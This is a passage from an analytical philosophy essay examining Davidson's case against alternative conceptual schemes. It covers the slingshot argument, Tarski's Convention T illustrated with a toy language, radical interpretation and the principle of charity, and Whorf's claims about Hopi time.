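4. If both have ways to refer to the same items, we can translate one language into the other.
5. So the other language does not embody an alternative scheme.

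Davidson has a separate objection to the idea that a language might organise *only* sensations. Such a language would leave out knives and forks, railroads and mountains, which we also need to organise. He concedes that this doesn't answer someone who says that a scheme is a way of *coping* with sensory experience, since we might cope with experience by talking about mountains. It also won't persuade a philosopher who thinks that talk about mountains is really a complicated way of talking about sensations, though Davidson considers that view implausible and Quine had already given reasons against it.

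### Could organising create the items?

Davidson's closet example shows that arranging requires several things to arrange. But his list of organising words also includes "divide up", and we can divide something that is not yet in pieces. A baker makes biscuits by cutting up a single sheet of dough. If a conceptual scheme divides the world in this way, the scheme supplies the items, and premise 1 is false.

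On Goldberg's reading, Davidson finds a contradiction in the idea of organising content. Whatever a language organises must already have parts, yet the content was supposed to have no organisation before the language organised it. The dough example avoids this contradiction because dough can be cut without already having separate parts. A heap of unsorted books also avoids it, because the books are already separate but have no order. The contradiction applies only to a relativist who says both that content has no parts at all and that the scheme *arranges* it.

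Edward, in *Does the notion of organizing only apply to pluralities?*, looks for direct counterexamples to the claim that only pluralities can be organised. The best is a person who folds a sheet of paper into an origami swan, and so organises the paper, though it does not come in a definite number of parts. Two other examples are a circle of radius zero, which is a set of points with only one member, and a family of one. These are limiting cases of organising several things, and Davidson could allow for them with a small amendment. Edward also imagines a chef who organises the oil on a plate of rice while thinking of it as one continuous thing.

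The same doubt applies to Kant, who held that we have no objects to tell apart until synthesis gives us them. Edward quotes Hans-Johann Glock's remark that organising experience is part of an elaborate doctrine in Kant and not a loose metaphor. Edward adds that many later writers can adopt this doctrine and say that other people have different concepts that play the same role. Davidson's comparison with organising a closet fits neither view well.

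Edward raises a further problem with premise 1. It looks like an analytic truth about organising, but Davidson follows Quine in rejecting analytic truths. Davidson could reply that he is only reporting how people use the word "organise" and how little sense they make of other uses. That avoids the inconsistency, but it makes the premise a generalisation about usage, open to counterexamples such as origami and dough.

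A Davidsonian can give the better answer that we can identify the dough before the baker cuts it and describe any shape she cuts, so if she has words for the shapes, we can translate them. To get a complete failure of translation, the relativist must suppose that we can describe neither the dough nor the cuts. The relativist is then claiming only that some people divide something somehow. The dough example doesn't show that this claim is false. But Davidson wanted to know whether the idea of organising could give us a test for what counts as a language when translation fails, and this claim is too empty to provide one.

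Edward (2013), in *From an Analysis of the Notion of Organization to Limits on Conceptual Diversity*, proposes to drop the word "organise". On his account, people apply the concepts of their scheme according to certain norms, and the resulting picture of the world is *sensitive* to how the world is. Talk of the sun rising is sensitive in this way even if, strictly speaking, the sun does not rise. Edward sees no reason why a picture containing many things could not be sensitive to a reality that does not consist of many things, and he is right that Davidson's closet example gives none. But his proposal faces the earlier difficulty. A thermometer is also sensitive to the world, so the proposal needs concepts and norms to exclude it, and we would then need some way to recognise that a group of untranslatable creatures was applying concepts according to norms.

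### Must two languages organise the same items?

Premise 2 is weaker than premise 1. Even if every language organises *some* items, it does not follow that there are items every language organises, just as guests can each bring a bottle without all bringing the same one. Edward, in *Pragmatic self-refutation, the denial of water, and alternative conceptual schemes*, finds a counterexample in Davidson's own remarks. Davidson's list for the Pacific contains shores, islands and fish, but not the water. Someone else might organise the same ocean and include the water.

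Davidson can accept that the lists differ, since we can name water as easily as fish, and volumes as easily as works. The relativist needs a list on which we could name nothing, but then it is hard to say why both lists describe the same ocean. We might point to the place where the other people swim and fish, but if we can tell which of their sounds go with which parts of that place, we have begun to translate them.

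Premise 4 is stronger than shared items can justify. Edward suggests that people who individuate the same items might share only the concepts of identity and difference, though he expects a follower of Davidson to reply that nobody can have those concepts without many related ones. Two languages could refer to the same ten pebbles and each have twenty predicates for them, with no predicate in one matching any in the other, because there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible selections of pebbles that a predicate could apply to. We could list the pebbles to which a foreign predicate applied, but we couldn't tell from the list whether the predicate applied to an eleventh. Davidson acknowledges that a predicate in one language may have no equivalent in another, and says that we can identify such gaps because the languages share a stock of objects. So shared items make it unlikely that translation fails completely,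 but they don't make the other language "very like our own".

A defender of premise 2 can appeal to Davidson's account of how we understand anyone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that an utterance has many causes, and an interpreter settles on one by finding something in the surroundings to which she and the speaker both respond. If nobody counts as a speaker unless an interpreter could do this, every language must concern some things that we can also pick out. This would give Davidson the shared items he needs, but the support would come from his theory of radical interpretation, not from the idea of organising. In radical interpretation, an interpreter works out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together from scratch. Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig (2005), in *Donald Davidson*, argue that this project fails. They count the impossibility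 of alternative schemes among the conclusions Davidson drew from it, and hold that most of the important ones lack adequate support.

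## Davidson's second step: fitting experience is being true, and truth needs translation

If the idea of organising experience cannot explain what makes an untranslatable activity a language, the idea of fitting experience might. A relativist could say that the Plutonians have a conceptual scheme because their beliefs cope with what happens to them, whether or not we understand what they say. This avoids the problem with closets and oceans, because a theory can fit the course of experience even if experience does not come in separate items.

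Davidson's argument against this proposal runs roughly as follows:

1. What fits experience is sentences, usually many of them together, and not single words.
2. Sentences fit experience when the evidence supports them.
3. Sentences that all possible evidence would support are true.
4. To say that sentences fit the facts, or fit the world, adds nothing to saying that they are true.
5. So an alternative scheme would be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we cannot translate.
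6. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation into a language we know.
7. So "largely true but not translatable" gives us no usable test for an alternative scheme.

The word "largely" allows people who share a scheme to disagree about details. Experience is only evidence for accepting sentences, and those sentences may be about brick houses rather than sensations.

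### Can a theory fit all the evidence and be false?

A theory can agree with all the evidence gathered so far and still be false, so Davidson considers all possible sensory evidence, past, present and future. Even fitting all of that may not guarantee truth. Isaac Newton believed that every body is either at rest or moving in absolute space, but his laws imply that no experiment could show whether the solar system as a whole is at rest in it or drifting at a steady speed. Suppose one theory adds to Newton's laws the claim that the solar system is at rest, and another adds that it drifts at ten kilometres a second. Every possible observation supports both theories equally, but they contradict each other, so at least one is false. Quine accepted the general point. As Wang notes, he thought that more than one theory could fit the totality of possible experience.

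Davidson says that the totality of evidence is "just what it takes to make our sentences or theories true." If "evidence" includes the solar system's actual motion through absolute space, then a theory that fits all the evidence must be true. But then "evidence" no longer means something we could experience, and premise 3 is true only by definition.

A better defence is that the relativist needs the link between fit and truth more than Davidson does. A relativist who admits that a scheme can fit all experience and still be false can no longer argue that two schemes are both true because both fit. Like sensitivity to the world, fit without truth also fails to distinguish languages from other things. Even a tide clock fits the course of experience in a harbour.

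Aune objects that an alternative scheme might give an erroneous picture of the world, so we should not assume that every scheme "fits" anything. A relativist who believes in rival truths can't use this objection, because a largely false scheme doesn't offer one. Aune can, because he believes that there is one world, that truth is correspondence with it, and that people can still conceive of it in fundamentally different ways. Davidson's premises about fit don't count against that view.

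Wang doubts that the sentences of an alternative scheme must be true or false from our point of view. He imagines a Chinese physician who says that excess yin in a person's spleen makes it hurt. Wang thinks a Western physician would not call this false, because she can't tell whether it asserts anything. The example is persuasive for the theoretical sentences of Chinese medicine. But the two physicians can presumably agree that the patient has a spleen and is in pain, so translation has not failed completely.

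### The slingshot

A relativist might give up talk of experience and say that a scheme fits *the facts*. Davidson replies that "no thing", whether an experience, a fact or the world, makes a sentence true. "My skin is warm" is true if and only if my skin is warm, and stating this condition requires mentioning skin but not a fact. In defence he cites his "True to the Facts" (1969), where he argues that if true sentences correspond to facts, they all correspond to the same one. It would then be pointless to explain the truth of "snow is white" by a fact about snow, since the same fact would make "grass is green" true.

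Philosophers call this argument the slingshot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Slingshot Argument* presents it as a series of four sentences. With snow and grass as the examples, they are:

- Snow is white.
- The *x* such that *x* is Socrates and snow is white = the *x* such that *x* is Socrates.
- The *x* such that *x* is Socrates and grass is green = the *x* such that *x* is Socrates.
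- Grass is green.

The long description in the second sentence refers to Socrates if snow is white and to nothing if it is not. The second sentence is therefore true exactly when snow is white, so it is logically equivalent to the first. The third sentence replaces one description of Socrates with another, and it is logically equivalent to the fourth. If logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same fact, and exchanging two descriptions of one thing never changes the fact, then all four sentences correspond to the same fact. Since any two true sentences could have taken the places of "snow is white" and "grass is green", there is only one fact.

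The main objection is that someone who believes in many facts has no reason to allow both replacements. Haze (2011), in *An Analysis of Davidson's Slingshot Argument*, shows that if we allowed them everywhere, we could start from the claim that a chameleon called Euclid is green because grass is green, and conclude that Euclid is green because Davidson wrote "True to the Facts". We plainly cannot make such replacements after "because", and Davidson has not shown that we can make them after "corresponds to the fact that".

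Believers in facts disagree about which replacement to reject. Jon Barwise, John Perry and John Searle deny that logically equivalent sentences always correspond to the same fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a drawback, which is that two different facts could then exist in the same possible circumstances. Rejecting the exchange of descriptions is easier. According to Bertrand Russell, a description is part of a claim that exactly one thing meets a certain condition, not a name for something. On that analysis, the second sentence in the series is partly about snow and the third is partly about grass, so there is little temptation to think that they correspond to one fact. One can reject the slingshot and still agree with much of what Davidson says about truth. *The Primitive Thesis* (2015) defends his view that nobody can define truth in more basic terms, but argues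 that most slingshots fail.

Davidson has therefore not proved that nothing makes a sentence true, but his argument about schemes requires only a weaker claim. Suppose there are many facts, and a relativist says that the sentences of Plutonian fit them. To tell us *which* fact a Plutonian sentence fits, she has to complete the phrase "the fact that …" with a sentence of ours, and so begin to translate. If she says only that each sentence fits some fact, she gives us no way to recognise a scheme beyond saying that its sentences are true. So Davidson can keep premise 4, in the form required here, without the slingshot.

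### Convention T in a small language

Davidson's claim that truth depends on translation relies on the work of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who showed in the 1930s how to define truth for certain formal languages. Tarski called his test of whether such a definition is correct Convention T. A theory of truth for a language passes if it entails, for every sentence *s* of the language, a statement of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* is a translation of *s* into the language of the theory. When we describe English in English, *p* can be *s* itself, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white."

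A small invented language, Minim, shows how such a theory works. It has two names, "tor" and "vel", and two predicates, "bim" and "dak". A predicate followed by a name is a sentence. Putting "nu" in front of a sentence makes another sentence, and so does joining two sentences with "ka" and enclosing them in brackets. A theory of truth for Minim, stated in English, needs seven rules:

1. "tor" refers to Mars.
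2. "vel" refers to Venus.
3. "bim" applies to a thing if and only if it is red.
4. "dak" applies to a thing if and only if it has a moon.
5. A predicate followed by a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.
6. "nu" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
7. Two sentences joined by "ka" are true if and only if both of them are true.

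Take the sentence "(bim tor ka nu dak vel)". By rule 7, it is true if and only if "bim tor" is true and "nu dak vel" is true. By rule 6, the second condition holds if and only if "dak vel" is not true. By rule 5, the whole sentence is true if and only if "bim" applies to what "tor" refers to and "dak" does not apply to what "vel" refers to. Rules 1 to 4 then give the result:

"(bim tor ka nu dak vel)" is true if and only if Mars is red and Venus does not have a moon.

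The seven rules give a result of this kind for every Minim sentence, although the language has infinitely many. None of the rules mentions translation, but we need it to judge whether they are the right rules. Suppose we change rule 3 so that "bim" applies to a thing if and only if it is red *and seven is a prime number*. Seven is prime, so "bim" still applies to exactly the red things, and the new theory still classes every Minim sentence correctly as true or false. But it now entails that "bim tor" is true if and only if Mars is red and seven is prime. This statement is true, and the new theory fails Convention T only because "Mars is red and seven is prime" does not translate "bim tor".

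Goldberg illustrates the same point with Spanish. The statement "'La nieve es blanca' is true if and only if grass is green" is true because both halves are true, but Tarski's test excludes it because the Spanish sentence is about snow. To know that a theory passes the test, we must already know what the foreign sentences mean and be able to express it in the language of the theory. Davidson thinks this test, Convention T, embodies our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth, and he infers that we can't separate that concept from translation.

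### Does Convention T tell us what truth is?

Davidson admits that Convention T is not a definition of truth, and that it does not hint at a single definition for all languages. We can't learn anything about truth in Spanish from the rules for Minim. He says only that Convention T "suggests, though it cannot state," something common to truth in every language.

That is a weak basis for premise 6. Tarski asked what a correct definition of truth for a language would be like when we have another language that can express everything in it. His test does not apply to a language when we have no such second language. It also requires translation only into the language of the theory, which need not be ours. A Plutonian logician could state a theory of truth for Plutonian in an enlarged version of Plutonian and pass the test. At most, it follows that truth in a language goes with translatability into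 *some* language.

Aune thinks that truth has nothing to do with translation. When we call a remark true, he says, we mean that certain objects are as the speaker says they are, and this relation does not depend on translating the remark. Ordinary talk supports him. If a friend I trust tells me that everything in a Hungarian letter is true, I understand her, even though I can't translate any of the letter.

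Davidson can answer that I understand my friend because I assume somebody could tell me what the letter says. If I apply "largely true" to Plutonian, where nobody could tell me, I know only that things are somehow as the Plutonians say they are. This makes the phrase "true but not translatable" useless for telling a language from other behaviour, but Davidson would have to show that the phrase is a contradiction to prove that no such language could exist. His cautious conclusion in the passage about Tarski is well supported. He says only that there is not much hope for a *test* of radically different schemes that separates truth from translation.

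The claim that truth needs translation is also in tension with Davidson's own account of interpretation. Goldberg explains that Tarski takes translation for granted and defines truth, and that Davidson reverses this procedure by taking truth for granted and using it to find out what speakers mean. An interpreter who starts with only the notion of truth seems to understand it before she can translate anything. Davidson can reply that she has a general idea of truth from the start, but can apply it to a foreign sentence only by working out, in her own words, when that sentence is true. She therefore learns at the same time which sentences are true and what they mean. This reply explains how truth and translation depend on each other in practice, but not why there could be no truths she could not translate.

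### Rescher and understanding without translation

As Wang reports, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1980) rejected translatability as the mark of a language, arguing that relativists need not accept a requirement imposed from outside. Davidson's answer is that the requirement follows from the relativists' own claim that a language is something that fits the world. This answer works against anyone who accepts premise 6, but Rescher has more reason to deny that premise than any other.

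Rescher's side also needs another way to recognise a language, and one candidate is whether people can learn to understand it. *In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) argues that understanding does not require translation. Bilingual people do not translate in their heads when they talk, and adults can learn a language by living among its speakers. If we could understand a language only by translating it into one we already knew, no child could learn a first language. *Translation, Interpretation and Understanding* (Jennings, 1988) uses examples from anthropology to argue that people can understand schemes they cannot translate into English.

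Davidson's best reply is that someone who has learned the foreign language can add its words to English. English speakers borrowed "taboo" from Tongan and now use it to explain what Tongans meant. Similarly, a bilingual person could state a truth theory for the foreign language in an enlarged English. But if "translatable into English" allows adding whatever words we would have to learn, almost any language a human could learn is translatable. The relativist can accept this and say that languages differ in scheme when we have to learn new concepts to understand them. The reply still counts against complete failure of translation, because nobody understands the language the extreme relativist has in mind, whereas somebody does understand the languages Sankey and Jennings defend.

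### The charge of verificationism

Verificationism is the view that a claim makes sense only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Few philosophers now accept it, and critics suspect that Davidson relies on it. Georgetown University's *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* states the charge that Davidson confuses whether we have reason to believe that a community speaks a language with whether it does.

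Davidson can limit the requirement to meaning. A fossil under the seabed exists whether or not anyone could find it. Meaning is different, because children learn what words mean from what other people say and do in circumstances everyone can observe. In later writings that Goldberg quotes, Davidson says there is no more to meaning than a suitably equipped person could learn by observation. This is a substantial claim about language, but a person can accept it without being a verificationist about anything else.

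The difficulty is the phrase "suitably equipped". Plutonian children learn Plutonian from their parents, so its meanings are publicly available on Pluto. Human beings might still lack the senses or the intelligence to learn it. To rule out a language that we could never interpret, Davidson must also show that we could learn any language another creature can learn, and this does not follow from the fact that meaning is public.

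### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), gives a reason to think that other creatures might have concepts that we could never acquire. Some people permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old, so they cannot acquire certain concepts that other adults have and can never understand certain truths. Nagel imagines beings whose minds exceed ours as much as ours exceed those people's. It seems that these beings could know truths for which we will never have the concepts. If someone with the mental age of a nine-year-old argued that there are no truths that his language cannot express, he would be wrong, and we could give examples. Nagel sees no reason to think that we would be in a better position if we made the same argument. He quotes Davidson's remark that we do not understand truth independently of translation, and treats Davidson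 as an idealist who limits reality to what human beings could think about.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, notes that Nagel never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski, so Nagel explains why Davidson's conclusion is unattractive without examining his reason for it. Edward also offers Davidson a way to accept truths that we could never understand. He imagines a child who knows how to play chess and watches a player resign because the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The child can't follow the explanation, however often the players repeat it, even though it uses only concepts she has, such as *king* and *move*. A truth can therefore be expressible in someone's language and still be too complicated for her to grasp. Davidson could say that superior beings know many such truths and could state them all in English sentences that no human being could follow.

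Edward's example answers the charge that Davidson limits reality to what we can understand, but it does not answer Nagel's original case, in which people lack the concepts themselves. Davidson's best reply is that the failure of translation there is only partial. We can talk to the nine-year-olds about food, weather and other people, and we know that they lack certain concepts because we understand so much else of what they say. Superior beings could presumably discover our limits in the same way. This reply defends Davidson's claim that translation cannot fail completely, but only by giving up the stronger claim that every truth in any language has a translation into ours.

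### One-way translation

Translation between the nine-year-olds and other adults works better in one direction than in the other. Davidson set such asymmetries aside, but they matter because he requires languages that share a scheme to translate into *one another*. Every sentence of Minim has an English translation, but Minim cannot express "Jupiter is larger than Mars" or "every planet is round". By Davidson's definition, English and Minim therefore belong to different schemes, although an English speaker would find nothing alien in Minim. For a speaker of Minim, most of English is also largely true but not translatable, which is what Davidson says we cannot make sense of.

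Tarski's work provides a less artificial case. He proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. We can define it only in a richer language, which therefore contains a predicate, "true in the first language", that cannot be translated into the first. So the theory from which Davidson draws the link between truth and translation depends on pairs of languages in which only one can be fully translated into the other. Sankey uses the same arrangement. A historian can use English to describe the vocabularies of two scientific theories and show that a term of the first cannot be defined in the second. She does not contradict herself, because she explains the term in English, not in the vocabulary that lacks it.

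One could reply that nobody speaks only Minim, and that natural languages have no such gaps. The American philosopher Jerrold Katz, for one, proposed the general principle that speakers of any language can translate, without loss of meaning, whatever speakers of another can say. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, finds that linguists' counterexamples severely damage Katz's exact principle, but that the evidence is hard to interpret and a slightly weaker principle might still hold. Davidson would be unwise to rest his case on an unsettled question in linguistics.

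He has a better reply, which is that a richer language does not conflict with a weaker one. Every truth in Minim, such as a truth about Mars, stays true when we translate it into English. English can also express truths that Minim cannot. This is a modest conceptual difference, since some people have concepts that others lack, but it does not make truth relative to a scheme.

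## When translation fails only in part

Real languages, unlike Plutonian, translate into one another well enough for us to notice the gaps. A relativist who no longer claims that translation can fail completely can therefore claim more modestly that two peoples share many concepts, and that the shared ones let us identify where their other concepts differ. Davidson asks in reply how an interpreter could tell whether a speaker had a different concept or just a different opinion.

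### How an interpreter starts from nothing

Imagine an interpreter who arrives among German speakers with no dictionary, no guide and no knowledge of any related language. Davidson allows her one kind of evidence: which sentences people hold true, and in what circumstances. He thinks she can often discover that someone holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. Siantonas (2023) discusses Davidson's example of a man called Kurt who says "Es regnet". If we follow the steps that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives for a similar case, she reasons like this:

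1. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him at noon on Saturday.
2. Kurt and his neighbours hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near them.
3. "Es regnet", spoken by a person at a certain time, is true if and only if it is raining near that person at that time.

The interpreter reaches the generalisation about Kurt and his neighbours by collecting more observations, but the statement about when "Es regnet" is true does not follow from it. The sentence might mean that the gods are weeping. If Kurt's people believe that the gods weep whenever it rains, they would hold the sentence true on exactly the same occasions as if it meant that it is raining.

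Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends both on what he means by it and on what he believes. The interpreter could work out Kurt's meanings if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if she knew his meanings, but she starts with neither. She is like someone who has to find two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten. Davidson's solution is to hold belief steady. Following the principle of charity, she assumes that Kurt mostly believes what she would believe in his place, and uses that assumption to assign meanings.

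The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the principle of charity into two assumptions. The first is that speakers reason logically, which helps an interpreter find the structure of their language. For instance, Quine suggested that a word means "and" if people accept a sentence formed with it exactly when they accept both of the sentences it joins. The second assumption is that speakers are usually right about things in plain view.

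Charity still leaves room for mistakes. On a dry but cloudy day, a woman across a room might see condensation running down the window and say "Es regnet". The interpreter should conclude that the woman is wrong about the weather, not that the sentence means something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the interpreter keeps revising her accounts of people's beliefs and meanings in light of each other until the two fit together. She may withdraw any particular belief she has attributed to a speaker, but she can't stop relying on charity.

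Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, doubts that an interpreter can easily identify the sentences that Kurt, a German speaker, holds true. Before she understands any German, she would have to know that he thinks "Es regnet" is true, and not merely probable or desirable. Davidson came to agree that she must also learn about a speaker's desires, and he later tried to derive beliefs, desires and meanings together from a speaker's preferences about which sentences should be true. The interpreter then has more to work out at once, and she still has to separate meaning from belief.

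### The ketch and the yawl

Davidson thinks we solve small versions of this problem all the time in our own language. Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats with the smaller mast nearer the stern, but that mast is ahead of the rudder on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The table lists two more remarks your companion might make.

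| What your companion says | Explained by a false belief | Explained by a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Look at that handsome yawl." | He thinks this boat's small mast is behind the rudder. | He sees where the mast is, and uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. |
| "It certainly isn't a ketch." | He is mistaken about where the mast is. | He uses "ketch" for what we call a yawl. |
| "Yawls have the small mast ahead of the rudder." | He is wrong about how people build yawls. | He is right about the boats that he calls yawls. |

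More evidence can change which explanation of the first two remarks is better. If the boat is far away and the sun is in his eyes, he has probably misjudged the position of the mast. If he then picks up binoculars and says, "Oh, it's a ketch after all," he almost certainly did misjudge it. But if he has a clear view, points to the mast ahead of the rudder and still calls the boat a yawl, he probably uses the word differently. Davidson reaches the same conclusion when the man's eyesight and view are good.

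The general remark about yawls is harder to explain, because your companion need not be wrong about any boat he has seen. You could tell him what other sailors call a yawl. If he answers that he has been wrong about yawls all his life, it seems that he meant by the word what they mean. Davidson would give this answer less weight, because he thinks a person's words can mean something that nobody else means by them, as long as his listeners can tell what he intends. But you already know which boats your companion is talking about and what he thinks they are like, so you can understand him without deciding whether he is mistaken about yawls or means something different by the word.

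### Neither many schemes nor one

Davidson applies the same reasoning to whole communities. Suppose that foreigners reject a sentence that we translate as something nearly everyone here firmly believes. We may be tempted to say that they have a different conceptual scheme. If we instead change the translation or make adjustments elsewhere, it may seem more natural to say that they have a different opinion.

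Davidson concludes that an interpreter who has to assume that people are right about most things could never be in a position to judge that their concepts or beliefs were *radically* different from hers. He also says that no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute the smaller differences that remain to people's beliefs rather than their concepts. To answer the relativist, he also needs the reverse, that nothing can force us to attribute them to concepts rather than beliefs. His reasoning supports both claims if it supports either.

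Davidson infers that we have no intelligible basis for saying that schemes differ. He does not conclude that all human beings share one scheme, because he thinks this claim is no clearer than the claim that their schemes differ. Similarly, if we can't explain what it would be for two melodies to differ in weight, it doesn't follow that all melodies weigh the same. So Davidson can accept that people think as differently as historians and travellers report. He objects only to saying that they have different schemes or that they share one.

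*Radical Interpretation and Alternative Conceptual Schemes*, a teaching handout, points to a gap in the argument about radical differences. Even if an English-speaking interpreter could never find that a people had beliefs radically unlike hers, an interpreter with a very different first language might give that people's sentences other meanings and find beliefs that English speakers would consider radically strange. Davidson could reply that meaning is public, so all competent interpreters should reach equivalent results, but this reply again assumes that every interpreter could learn what any other can.

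### Whether a blurred line matters

Two things can differ even if there is no sharp line between them. Children differ from adults, for example, though there is no exact moment at which a child becomes an adult. Davidson therefore has to claim more than that the boundary between concepts and beliefs is vague. He has to claim that evidence never settles whether a difference is in concepts or in beliefs.

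In 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether whales are fish. The state charged a fee for inspecting fish oil, and a merchant had refused to pay it on whale oil. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided against the merchant. The jurors may have had false beliefs about whales, or they may have used "fish" for anything that swims in the sea. If they had agreed, when asked, that whales breathe air and suckle their young, but still called a whale a fish, it would have been reasonable to conclude that their concept of a fish differed from the naturalist's.

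Someone could still insist that the jurors had the naturalist's concept and falsely believed that some fish suckle their young. Nothing forces us to reject that account, but evidence rarely forces a single conclusion, in science or in court. If Davidson means only that a determined person can always defend a rival explanation, his claim is true but too weak to show that there is no real difference between concepts and beliefs.

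Davidson has a better defence, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, which compares interpretation with measurement. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and it makes no sense to ask which is its real temperature. Davidson thinks two interpretations can differ in the same harmless way. If both account equally well for everything a speaker says and does, no further fact could make one right and the other wrong.

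Bennett gives a case that fits this comparison. Suppose that Kurt holds "Schnee ist weiss" true because snow is white. He might mean that snow is white, or that it has some other property that he believes all and only white things have. Following Quine, Bennett thinks that we should not try to decide between these two readings, because there is no real difference between them.

But unlike two temperature scales, the explanations of your companion's first remark about the yawl lead us to expect different things when he picks up the binoculars. Davidson has good grounds for saying that *some* differences can be attributed equally well to concepts or to beliefs, but he has not shown this for all of them. Even the remaining differences give the relativist little support, because we discover them by working out in our own words what the other person means.

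### Different classifications without disagreement

We have to choose between attributing a false belief and attributing a different meaning only when someone seems to reject what we accept. If one person says a coat is brown and another says it is grey, they disagree about its colour while agreeing that it is a coat. Many differences in classification involve no such conflict. The handout gives the example of two groups who divide the colour spectrum differently. If one group has a single word for a range of colours and the other has two, it isn't obvious that they disagree about anything. The removal firm that counted four volumes and the reader who counted three works did not disagree either.

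In such cases we can say that people have different concepts, and no change in the beliefs we attribute to them would remove the difference. Davidson can hardly deny this, since he accepts that one language may lack a word for what another picks out. "Neither many nor one" is therefore plausible only about schemes in the relativist's sense, which need an uninterpreted content, and can't mean that people never differ in their concepts. As with Minim and English, differences in concepts don't make truth relative if they involve no conflict.

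### Whether interpreters need charity

Davidson's conclusion about radical differences depends on how much agreement charity requires. N. L. Wilson introduced the principle of charity in 1959 for the narrower problem of what a name refers to. Siantonas retells Wilson's example, in which a man called Charles says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a certain Latin construction and was married to Boudica. The first four statements are true of Julius Caesar, and only the last is true of somebody else. Wilson concludes that Charles means Julius Caesar, because that makes as many of Charles's statements true as possible.

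Davidson argues that we cannot understand anyone without charity. When a guest says that there is milk in the fridge, I assume that she also knows what fridges are for and that they are cold. If she were wrong about enough of this, I would lose my reason for thinking that she was talking about a fridge. Davidson even doubted whether anyone had ever believed that the earth is flat, since people so wrong about the earth might not have been thinking about it. Siantonas replies that people had no reason to find the idea absurd until they had good evidence against it, such as the different stars that travellers see in distant places. Aristotle also names several earlier thinkers who believed it.

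The flat earth example suggests that an interpreter should look for beliefs she can explain, not simply for true ones. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed such a rule, the principle of humanity, under which we interpret people so that their beliefs and desires are connected with each other and with the world as much like ours as possible. In his example, Paul is at a party and says, "John is a philosopher." He has misheard a conversation about the man next to him, a stamp collector called Ron. A philosopher called John is out in the garden, but Paul has never met or heard of him. Grandy takes Paul to be wrong about Ron, because we can explain that mistake. Taking the remark to be about the man in the garden would make it true, but we could not explain how Paul knew about him.

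Hans-Johann Glock objects that an interpreter who applies the principle of humanity must work out what people would believe in a certain position, and that she can't know their position until she understands their beliefs. This is true of part of their position, but she can see whether it is raining or who is standing next to Paul before she understands a word they say.

Davidson came close to accepting Grandy's view. In 1973 he already told interpreters to allow for errors they could explain. He later agreed with the philosopher David Lewis that charity should make speakers intelligible rather than make them agree with us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it misleading to describe charity as maximising agreement.

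Bennett thinks that even Davidson's demand for *mostly* true beliefs is too strong. He agrees that an interpreter would do well to begin by assuming that speakers are right. But he thinks we could make sense of a creature that is wrong about most simple matters because of bad luck with its perceptions and a weak intellect. He finds it more plausible that we must see a speaker as reasonable. Davidson had argued that even an all-knowing interpreter would have to find speakers largely in agreement with her, so most of their beliefs must be true. Bennett accepts that the argument is valid but rejects the premise that understanding requires that much agreement, because it seems that an all-knowing interpreter could understand people who were mostly wrong.

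Some recent philosophers choose between interpretations by a standard other than true belief. Robert Williams thinks the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person's actions most rational in light of her experience, and Timothy Williamson thinks it is the one on which she knows most. Siantonas favours the interpretation on which she is best disposed to gain knowledge. The choice of standard matters in the sceptical example of a brain kept alive in a vat and fed artificial experiences. On Siantonas's account, the brain has many false beliefs about a world outside it, which is hard to say if we follow Davidson in preferring interpretations that make beliefs true.

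If humanity or one of these other standards is enough, Davidson has to give up part of his conclusion. An interpreter could find that a people had radically different beliefs about disease, the stars and the gods, if she could see how they came to hold them. She would still need to agree with them about many ordinary things, such as rain and rabbits, to work out what they were saying. So the argument still counts against the possibility of a people who share no beliefs with us, but not of one whose whole science is unlike ours. Kuhn would add that learning to interpret such a science is different from translating it.

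### Hopi and time

Whorf thought he had found a radically different view of the world in Hopi, the language of a Native American people in Arizona. In the 1930s he wrote that Hopi had no words, grammatical forms or constructions that refer directly to what English speakers call time. On his account, Hopi speakers distinguish what has become manifest from what is still coming to be, rather than dividing events into past, present and future. He also said that they don't count days like objects in a row. An English speaker says that visitors stayed ten days, whereas a Hopi speaker would say that they stayed until the eleventh day.

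The linguist Ekkehart Malotki tested these claims by recording how Hopi speakers talk. His *Hopi Time* (1983), which is more than 600 pages long, opens with a Hopi sentence about someone waking a girl early the next morning, at the hour when people pray to the sun. Malotki lists Hopi expressions for parts of the day, yesterday and tomorrow, months, seasons and years, as well as ways of counting days. He describes the verb ending *-ni* as a future tense.

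This evidence refutes Whorf's claim that Hopi has no expressions for time, but linguists still disagree about the grammar. Whorf had treated *-ni* as marking what a speaker expects. Bernard Comrie, who reviewed Malotki's book in 1984, found the case against Whorf devastating but doubted that *-ni* is a tense. Many of its uses, he noted, have less to do with when something happens than with whether it is possible or wanted. If he is right, Hopi may have no tenses. Its speakers could still talk about time, just as Mandarin speakers can say that something happened yesterday even though Mandarin verbs have no tenses.

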